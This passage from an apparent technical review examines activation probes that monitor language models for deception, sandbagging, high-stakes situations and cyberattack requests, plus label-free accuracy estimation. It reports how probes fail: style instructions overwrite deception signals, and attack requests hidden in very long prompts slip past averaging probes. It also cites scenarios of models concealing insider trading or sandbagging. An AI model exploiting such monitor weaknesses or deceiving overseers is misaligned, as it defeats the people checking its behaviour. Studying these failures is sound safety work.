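Here w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and w · ā is the weighted sum. Fitting finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe's score depends only on how far a reply's ā lies along that direction.

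To get a yes-or-no verdict, the developer sets a threshold τ and flags a reply if p > τ. The best threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

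Probes need very little extra computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their main probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion.

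### Why a probe fails on new data

Yoo and Skapars tried their role-play probe on three other datasets. In two of them, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information. In one, it has to decide whether to admit this in a report, and in the other, it has already hidden it and is asked to confirm that it did nothing wrong. The third dataset is about sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

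The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples from the new datasets did much better, with at least 0.936 on both insider-trading tasks and 0.869 on sandbagging. These probes were restricted to 100 directions that Yoo and Skapars had found in the role-play activations. So the activations contained the information needed to detect deception in the new settings, but training on the role-play data had given the first probe a direction that didn't generalise well.

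Suppose, for example, that a reply's activations can be summarised by two numbers, one for theatrical language (t) and one for concealment (c). In the role-play data, every deceptive reply has t = 3 and c = 1, and every honest reply has t = −3 and c = −1. Either number alone would separate the two groups perfectly. With a penalty on large weights, logistic regression gives more weight to the number that differs more between the groups, so its score is proportional to 3t + c.

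Among the insider-trading replies, concealment still separates deceptive replies (c = 1) from honest ones (c = −1). Theatrical language is now unrelated to honesty, so t is −1, 0 or 1 equally often in both groups. The probe gives deceptive replies scores of −2, 1 or 4 and honest ones −4, −1 or 2. The deceptive reply scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A probe that used c alone would have had an AUROC of 1.0, but the role-play data gave no reason to choose it.

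Real probes are far more prone to this kind of mistake. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any 231 points, however they are labelled. Many directions therefore fit the reference data equally well, and the penalty on large weights determines which one training selects, regardless of which would work on other data. This is the underdetermination problem from the previous section in thousands of dimensions.

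### Keeping only the components that transfer

If a probe fails because it relies on the wrong directions, a developer could try to remove those directions before fitting it. Yoo and Skapars did this with principal components. The first principal component of a dataset is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Yoo and Skapars took the first 100 components of the role-play activations and looked for a small subset on which a role-play probe would transfer.

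Their first method was a greedy search that starts with no components. It tries each of the 100 in turn, fitting a probe on the role-play data and measuring the probe's AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most, then repeats until no addition raises it by more than 0.001. On average the search kept 15 components for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. On examples held back from the search, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for the reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging.

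This search is an oracle, meaning it uses information a developer wouldn't normally have. The probe's weights come from role-play data, but the choice of components depends on labels from the new dataset. Someone with those labels could get slightly better results by training a new probe on them. The search is useful as evidence that role-play data can produce a probe that transfers well, if something steers the fit towards the right components.

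Simple rules for finding these components without the labels didn't work. Choosing the components with the most variance did well only on the confirmations, where the original probe already transferred. Choosing those the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave about the same results as the original probe. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the new dataset, which again requires labels, but the resulting probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. This is possibly because a component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but in opposite directions, so that a weight learned from role-play has the wrong sign.

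A language model was better at choosing components. For each one, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that got a 6, the highest rating given, both times. The new probe scored 0.881 on the reports, which closes 78% of the gap between the original probe and the oracle. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, which closes 25% of the gap there.

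The ratings look sensible, though they were sometimes wrong. For two of the new datasets, the greedy search had chosen both a component that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which GPT-5-mini rated 6, and one that contrasts talk of medical leave with project updates, which got a 3. The method has been tried on one model and one source of training data. Its weakest result was on the dataset least like role-play, which is the kind of data where a developer would need it most.

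### What a deception probe recognises

Other studies have examined more closely what a probe learns instead of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions when told to be honest and again when told to give false answers. Probes trained on these answers distinguished new honest answers from new false ones of the same kind almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

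Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, robot and poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion, where the probes did no better than guessing. From 4 billion parameters upwards, the probes seemed to get worse as the models got larger, which would be a problem for monitoring because developers most want to monitor their largest models.

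Kumar trained new probes for the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, adding answers in four of the styles to the training data and testing on the other four. The average AUROC on the unfamiliar styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. Kumar concludes that the earlier decline came from narrow training data, not from model size itself: all the original answers were in a neutral style, so the probes relied on superficial differences that a style instruction could overwrite. Larger models follow such instructions more faithfully and overwrite more of those differences.

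The extra styles explain only part of the recovery. In the second experiment, the probe for the 27-billion model read layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe trained without the extra styles scored 0.921 on the four test styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. The extra styles added the remaining 0.062. Kumar had picked the new layer during training with the varied data, so variety may also have helped identify a better layer. A developer who added styles but kept the old layer might see a different result. The 4-billion model's ordinary probe also improved on the same styles, from 0.78 in the first experiment to 0.916 in the second.

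Even the improved probes seem to detect that someone has told the model to lie, rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The 4-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.998 on the successful lies and 0.999 on these correct answers, and the 27-billion-parameter model's scored 1.000 and 0.998. A probe that detected false answers would have done badly on the correct ones. Detecting the instruction could still be useful for spotting malicious prompts, but it reveals little about a model that starts to deceive without being asked.

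Kumar also tested the probes on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. The factual-question probe for the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset in which the model's answers contradict its own beliefs. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.853, but a developer without labels from the new dataset could not have known to do this.

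Kumar infers from these failures that the forms of deception don't all share a single direction. Kumar also makes a weaker argument that one direction isn't enough because probes limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. Every linear probe reads a single direction, including the ones that scored 0.998. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and Yoo and Skapars found that variance was a poor guide to usefulness.

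Even perfect transfer between topics may not show that a probe has found a general deception signal. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected true and false answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, covering 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one topic had an AUROC of 1.000 on both of the others. However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected the fiction game would also have scored 1.000 on every topic.

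Nyoma therefore tried a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of game and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a family of models and 0.821 across families. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each one by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 shared prompts. The scores are still well above chance, so the probes had learned more than the wording of one template. But in both games the model is told to say something false, and the probes may have detected that instruction. A stricter test would also collect honest answers in the fiction game, by asking the model to stay in character and tell the truth.

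Prompt length may affect the results across model families. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, but transfer between Qwen and a third family held up. The padding itself seems to disturb Phi-3's activations, so it's hard to tell whether the original probe relied on length.

If probes often respond to what is in the prompt, they may not need the model's activations at all. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this by changing which activations a monitor could read. Their monitors had to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a document, had changed the model's answer. One monitor read the activations from the original conversation. Others read the activations the same model produced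 when it processed a paraphrase of the conversation, a copy in a different chat format, or a copy with an extra instruction at the top.

Most of the information remained after these changes. Across four models, monitors using the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the best alternative. The largest advantage over the best alternative in any test was 0.014. The original activations helped more in cases where paraphrasing the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour, which are also the cases where a transcript is least informative. In most other cases, the same model could recover nearly everything the monitor needed by rereading the text. The main practical advantage of the original activations is therefore that they are already available without extra computation.

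### Which training examples to add

In the example with theatrical language and concealment, the fitted probe would give theatrical language less weight if the reference data also included settings where it had nothing to do with honesty. A developer can get this variety from real deployment data or by having a language model write the examples.

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages to train their probe for high-stakes interactions, varying the topic, tone, length and language. To stop the probe from relying on particular words, they removed examples containing the words that most strongly gave away the label. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets unlike its training data, including medical notes and records of AI systems using software tools.

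The probe still relied on some of the shortcuts. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its classification when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". The probe also wasn't a strong stand-alone alarm, despite its good average AUROC. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. High-stakes conversations are presumably rarer in real traffic than in the test sets, where they made up half of the examples, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

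The probe improved with further training on labelled examples from the deployment setting. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, gave a clear gain. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best language model given only a prompt. Even with 256 deployment examples, a probe trained first on synthetic data beat one trained only on the deployment examples. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start gave slightly worse results than training on the synthetic data first.

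High-stakes situations may be an unusually easy case. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote training sets of up to 590 conversations for each property. Checkervarty told the models which kinds of conversation the probe would be used on, and measured how much worse the probe performed with only 80 examples.

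| Property | AUROC lost by cutting 590 examples to 80 | AUROC when trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.007 to 0.024 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.013 to 0.055 | 0.86 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.076 to 0.208 | 0.80 |

The last column largely explains the differences in the one before it. Within a single kind of conversation, the three properties were about equally easy to learn, and a probe made half of its eventual improvement with a median of 7 to 11 examples of that kind. For high-stakes situations, training on one kind also improved the probe on the others, but for instructions it mostly didn't. A model can fail to follow an instruction by refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document it was given, or repeating an old answer after the user supplies new information, and learning to detect refusals does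 little to help a probe detect contradictions.

Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a training set. Suppose the property covers K kinds of conversation, and T is the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The number of examples needed for a single kind should then be multiplied by about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If probes transfer perfectly between kinds, T and R are both 1, so a mixed set needs no more examples than a single kind. If they don't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so the developer needs a separate set of examples for every kind. For the instruction property, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured multiplier was about 5. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value in 8 of 13 cases with synthetic data and 12 of 14 with real data. The estimate is rough, but a developer can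 calculate T from the synthetic examples before seeing any deployment traffic.

Adding training examples helps little if they leave out the relevant kinds of conversation. When Checkervarty gave the writing models only a definition of following instructions and one example, probes trained on all 590 conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.71. For one writing model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. Describing the relevant kinds of conversation to the writing models raised the AUROC at 590 examples by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four models and by 0.03 for the fourth.

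Developers sometimes have almost no examples of the behaviour they want to detect. A well-behaved model may produce thousands of honest replies for every deceptive one found. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Using all available negative examples, instead of only as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The benefit nearly disappeared with 50 or more positive examples.

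The extra negatives did little to help the email-spam probes transfer to text messages. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests, they raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points. Using a language model to double the number of positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10 or 20 times this way hurt the probe, probably because it began to learn the language model's writing style. These results cover only spam and a standard honesty test, and it could be much harder to generate examples of a rare kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to describe.

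### Finding a short signal in a long input

Deployment inputs can also be much longer than those in the reference data, and averaging a probe's scores over a long input can hide a short harmful request. Suppose the probe gives each token of a request for help with a cyberattack a score of 10, and each token of ordinary computer code a score of −1. A request of 50 tokens followed by 50 tokens of code averages 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. If the same request is followed by enough code to bring the prompt to 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt containing only code.

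Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on attack requests placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, still missed 87.88%.

Their solution was to look at small windows. The probe computes a weighted average of the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens:

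v̄_t = (α_{t−9} v_{t−9} + … + α_t v_t) / (α_{t−9} + … + α_t)

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is the weight the probe gives it. The final score is the largest v̄_t in the prompt, so a suspicious passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although its training data included no long prompts.

Taking the largest value risks false alarms, because a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of places where a harmless passage might look suspicious. One of the other designs that Kramár and colleagues tried missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.23% for the window probe. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better than the window probe on both counts, missing 1.34% of attacks and flagging 1.17% of harmless prompts. But training it took 22 times the computing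 resources, mainly because the activations for such long texts don't fit in the chips' memory.

Better pooling doesn't solve every problem with the probe. The window probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included such attacks. A threshold that works on one kind of input can also fail on another. Another probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts but 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security.

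The best way to pool information across tokens also depends on the property being detected. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with probes that took every token into account, including by simple averaging, while probes that relied on the highest-scoring token or window did worse on most datasets. Whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, whereas a request for malicious code can fit in one sentence.

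### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A developer can combine a probe, which takes little compute, with a language model, which has broader judgement, by using the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for this score. Their system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts in between.

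When this cascade used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage and passed about 8% of prompts to it, it had a lower weighted error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. But the uncertainty is large, and the error bars of most options overlap. The evidence is much stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy.

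McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model can beat the better of the two. This held for several language models, including some that did worse than the probe on their own. They attribute this to probes and language models making different mistakes, so that each can correct some of the other's. In one comparison, a cascade that used a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of conversations did as well as using that model on all of them.

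McKenzie and colleagues advise against deploying the rule they used to choose which conversations to pass to the language model. They passed on those whose probe scores were closest to the median, because the probe's probabilities weren't well calibrated and a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest doubt. This works when half of the test cases are high-stakes, as in their experiment, because the median then falls near the boundary between the two groups. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median score would belong to a typical harmless conversation, and the language model would receive cases that were never in doubt. Thresholds like those of Kramár and colleagues don't have this problem.

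A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. In the example of the long prompt, averaging gave the hidden attack almost exactly the same score as a harmless prompt, so the attack would reach the language model only if the lower threshold were so low that nearly everything did. Distribution shift often produces confident errors, because a probe that relies on the wrong feature will still give a confident score when that feature points clearly in one direction. A developer can check for these errors by also sending the language model a small random sample of the prompts that the probe classifies as harmless.

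### When the monitored model changes

Model updates can also change activations, even when the input text is the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts the model should refuse.

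Fine-tuning degraded the probes far more often than quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases after quantization, depending on the quantization method. Probes for personal information degraded most often, with a large drop in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect prompts to refuse. The refusal probes still worked fairly well even when the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model handles unsafe requests.

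Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. Duan also got the old probe working again by realigning the updated model's activations, which required no labels. In a follow-up test, this realignment fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

A developer still needs labelled examples to confirm that a repair has worked. Duan could reuse the old ones because all four properties belong to the prompt, and a harmful request is still harmful after the model has changed. But the old labels for a deception probe may no longer be correct, because the updated model may reply differently to the same prompt.

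## Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often need to know how accurate a system will be overall in a new setting, as well as which of its answers look doubtful. Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customers' messages by topic. Experts checked 1,000 messages from its home country and found that 90% were sorted correctly. The company then expands to a second country, where it has thousands of messages and the classifier's output for each, but no expert verdicts. No method can estimate the new accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, so each one has to assume something about how the classifier makes mistakes.

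Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this task "performance prediction". They distinguish methods that use only a model's outputs on the new data from methods that also use the training data, for example by comparing how often models agree in each setting.

### Three estimates from the same confidence scores

For each message, the classifier gives every topic a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. If that is 85% on the new messages, the company predicts 85% accuracy. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new messages.

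Many classifiers are overconfident even at home. Suppose average confidence on the home messages was 95%, 5 points above the true accuracy. The difference-of-confidences method assumes that this gap stays the same:

new accuracy ≈ old accuracy + (new average confidence − old average confidence)

This gives 90% + (85% − 95%) = 80%.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed, counts low-confidence cases instead of averaging confidence over all cases. The company sets a threshold so that the share of home messages scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on those messages. If the error rate is 10%, the threshold is the 10th percentile of the home confidence scores. The company then counts how many new messages fall below the threshold. If 25% do, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The three methods therefore predict accuracies of 85%, 80% and 75% for the same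 messages.

The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Some wrong answers score above it and some right answers score below it. A little algebra shows how far off the estimate is:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of cases that are wrong but above the threshold − share that are right but below it

The two shares are equal on the home messages because the company chose the threshold to make them equal. The method assumes they stay equal in the new country.

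The error rate and the share of messages scoring below the threshold can stay equal even if accuracy falls a lot. Suppose all the errors come from ambiguous messages, such as technical questions that mention an invoice. In the original data, 20% of messages are ambiguous, and the classifier gets half of them wrong. Half of the ambiguous messages also score below the threshold, though not always the ones it gets wrong. If 50% of the new messages are ambiguous, the error rate and the share below the threshold both rise from 10% to 25%. Garg and colleagues prove that their method estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model of this kind, where only the frequency of a misleading feature changes. But if the new ambiguous messages are also harder, and the classifier gets 80% of them wrong with the same confidence as before, the true accuracy is 60% and the estimate is still 75%.

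A single threshold can also hide opposite errors on different labels. The classifier might be overconfident when it predicts "billing" and underconfident when it predicts "technical". These errors can cancel out, but they would stop doing so if billing questions became more common. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each predicted label.

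### Disagreement between models

If the company can train the classifier again with a different random seed, it can use how often the two versions disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This needs no confidence scores, but it doubles the compute needed for training.

Suppose 80% of all possible training runs would answer "billing" for each message in some group, and 20% would answer "technical". Two random runs then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of these messages. If the runs are calibrated as a group, "billing" is the right answer for 80% of the messages, so a random run's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, the same as the agreement rate. In a new country, "billing" might be right for only 60% of such messages. Accuracy would fall to 56%, but the runs would still agree on 68%. The method therefore relies on the runs being calibrated as a group in the new setting, which Garg and colleagues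 say is rare.

A 2022 study compared these methods, mainly on image classifiers. The models' confidence was first adjusted by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence fit the reference labels. Scaling alone cut the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points on natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The table shows the average error of each estimate in points. Living-17 is a set of animal photos, and "new subtypes" means that the test photos show kinds of animal missing from the training data.

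| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos, natural shift | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet photos, natural shift | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

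Average thresholded confidence did best in every row, but its error on new subtypes would be too large for most decisions. Disagreement did especially badly on the Amazon reviews, possibly because both runs started from the same pretrained language model and made similar mistakes.

A more cautious analyst could instead estimate an upper limit on the error. One way is to train a second classifier to agree with the original on the reference data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If even this classifier rarely disagrees with the original on the new data, the error rate probably hasn't risen much. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three ways of training the second classifier. On one set of pixelated photos, where the true error was 32.0%, they gave limits of 28.1%, 47.9% and 76.9%. The first was too low, and the last was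 too high to be much use. In another test, deliberate tampering with the photos raised the true error to 35.7%, and all three limits were too low.

### Fitting a line through many models

When researchers test many classifiers on old and new data and plot each one's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old, the points often lie close to a straight line. This pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, is hard to use for prediction because fitting the line requires labels from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

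A company with several classifiers can therefore measure how often each pair agrees on the old messages and on the new ones, and fit a line through these points. It can then apply the line to each classifier's old accuracy to estimate its accuracy on the new messages. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.02, an old accuracy of 90% gives an estimate of 0.8 × 90% + 2% = 74%.

Baek and colleagues convert every rate with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, because this makes the points lie closer to a line. For ImageNetV2, a new version of the ImageNet test photos, the line for agreement had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. An accuracy of 80% on the original test photos has a probit value of 0.842. The agreement line maps this to 0.544, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.7%. The true line for accuracy, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept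 of −0.309, gives 68.7%, so the estimate would be 2 points too high.

A second version of the method also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. Write z for the probit function and a for the fitted slope. For any two models, labelled 1 and 2,

½ [z(new accuracy₁) + z(new accuracy₂)] = z(new agreement) + a · (½ [z(old accuracy₁) + z(old accuracy₂)] − z(old agreement))

Every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models give three equations, which are enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more models, the analyst finds the values that fit all the equations best.

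On eight shifts where agreement followed a line, this version had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points, compared with 0.7 to 4.4 points for average thresholded confidence. The improvement was small, though larger for inaccurate models. The greater advantage is that an analyst can check whether the agreement points lie on a line before trusting the estimate. The points did not lie on a line for Camelyon17, a set of cancer-tissue images, and the error was 5.5 points.

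The check can still miss a failure. For random forests and several other kinds of classifier, agreement often follows a line, but not the same line as accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a similar problem with neural networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Copies that differ only in the order of their fine-tuning data make similar mistakes on new data, so their agreement hardly falls and the fitted line overestimates their accuracy.

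Starting each copy with a different random final layer made their errors diverse enough. For models fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions and tested on questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were then off by an average of 3.5% of the true score, compared with 9.6% when only the data order varied. Combining GPT, OPT and Llama models also worked, with relative errors of 1.6% to 6.3% on four sets of questions. Average thresholded confidence had errors of 4.0% to 24.4%, but it had to predict exact matches, while the line method predicted a score that gives partial credit.

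These comparisons left out shifts where agreement was far from linear. On those shifts, average thresholded confidence was usually the better method. On noisy ImageNet photos, its relative error was 13%, compared with 50% for the line method. But Baek and colleagues had found the line method more accurate on Camelyon17, where average thresholded confidence was off by 11.9 points. If the check fails, an analyst can't assume that either method will be accurate.

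### Checking whether predictions are spread out

If a classifier labelled every new message "billing" with 99% confidence, its average confidence would predict 99% accuracy, even if many of the messages were about something else. Measures of dispersity, which is how widely the predictions are spread over the possible labels, can detect this failure.

One score that combines confidence with dispersity is

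entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two labels, it is 0 if one label has all the probability and 1 if the probability is split evenly. A classifier scores 1 − 0 = 1 if it is certain about every message and uses each label half the time. It scores 0 − 0 = 0 if it always predicts "billing" with certainty, and 1 − 1 = 0 if it gives each label 50% every time.

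*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures on image classifiers. The best overall was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a matrix in which each row holds the classifier's probabilities for one photo. It is largest when the rows are confident and favour different labels. Across many test sets, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89% for average thresholded confidence and 86% for average confidence. The difference was greatest where confidence predicted accuracy poorly. For one model on corrupted ImageNet photos, the nuclear norm explained 97% of the variation and average thresholded confidence explained 41%.

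The nuclear norm doesn't estimate accuracy directly, however. Deng and colleagues had to relate it to accuracy using labelled photos that they had corrupted in various ways, so it requires more labels than the thresholding method. Combined measures also tend to work best when the true labels are about equally common. They became less reliable when the rarest label was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence and the difference of confidences did not. This makes combined measures unsuitable for many safety problems. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, a good detector should give nearly every reply the same label.

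### When the answers are free text

These methods suit classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot can express the same answer in many ways, so the probability of its exact wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the content. The line method also works for some short written answers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* fine-tuned GPT-2 to write its answers and scored them by word overlap. The estimates were off by 1.3 to 3.5 points on average. However, the method was unreliable for models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and the paper leaves long answers to future work.

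Developers can instead ask the model how confident it is, but the replies are often too coarse for setting a threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) collected such scores for 10,705 answers and found only 8 distinct values, with nearly all answers sharing one. Suppose the true accuracy on the reference answers is 70%, and 85% of those answers share one score, 5% score higher and 10% score lower. The threshold should leave 70% of answers above it, but the closest available one leaves 90%, so the estimate would be 20 points too high even before any shift. A small component trained to predict correctness gave continuous scores and did better, rejecting 82% of incorrect answers and accepting 76% of correct ones, but training it requires labels.

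*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026) tested language models that grade students' answers. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly reported confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, and its accuracy on three datasets was between 74% and 79%. Its average confidence was therefore not far from its accuracy, even though the individual scores were poor at identifying mistakes (AUROC 0.66 to 0.69). But fewer than 1% of the scores were below 0.6. If accuracy fell to 50% on a harder course and the scores stayed this high, their average would be well above the actual accuracy.

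Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, adds to the problem because it can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) corrects this without labels by using the model from before post-training, which tends to be better calibrated. It adjusts the assistant's confidence to match the earlier model's, but only on questions where both give the same answer, because otherwise the two confidences refer to different answers. The method assumes that the earlier model is still calibrated on the new questions, and a developer who only rents access to an assistant may not have the earlier model.

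Another substitute for confidence is self-consistency, or how often a model repeats its most common answer when asked the same question many times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from three OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, but that answer was right for only 48% of questions. Self-consistency would therefore have overestimated the model's accuracy by 41 percentage points.

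The difference-of-confidences formula wouldn't have fixed this. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.1's self-consistency was 46% and its accuracy 17%. From the GPQA results (48% accuracy and 89% self-consistency), the formula predicts an AIME accuracy of 48% + (46% − 89%) = 5%. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, which by itself makes repeated answers less likely, so there was little reason to expect the gap between agreement and accuracy to stay the same.

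Taking more samples doesn't remove confident errors. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, even though the students wrote their own prompts. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate and less overconfident. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the share of wrong answers among its high-agreement cases from 39% to 28%. In a smaller check on newer Claude models, the most capable one was also overconfident. Ding suggests post-training may be the cause but didn't test this.

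Self-consistency also takes a lot of compute if every question needs 50 answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) samples one extra answer per question and records only whether it matches the first. One match reveals little about a single question, but pooling the results over many questions with similar confidence scores shows how often answers with that score recur. The resulting score predicts agreement, so it misestimates accuracy when the rate of agreement differs from the rate of correct answers.

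Consistency can still work well if the gap is similar across models. *Operadic consistency* (2026) measured how consistently 12 language models answered multi-step questions, fitted a line from consistency to accuracy on 11 of them, and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The average error over four datasets was 3.0 points. But the twelfth model answered the same questions as the other 11, so anyone with the answers could grade it directly. The result doesn't show that the line would carry over to new questions.

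### Errors that several models share

A second model might expose mistakes that the first repeats confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the first model's answer to a second model and measure how unlikely the answer's words are under the second model. On general-knowledge, trivia and mathematics questions, this measure predicted correctness better than the first model's own uncertainty. It can't expose a mistake that both models would make.

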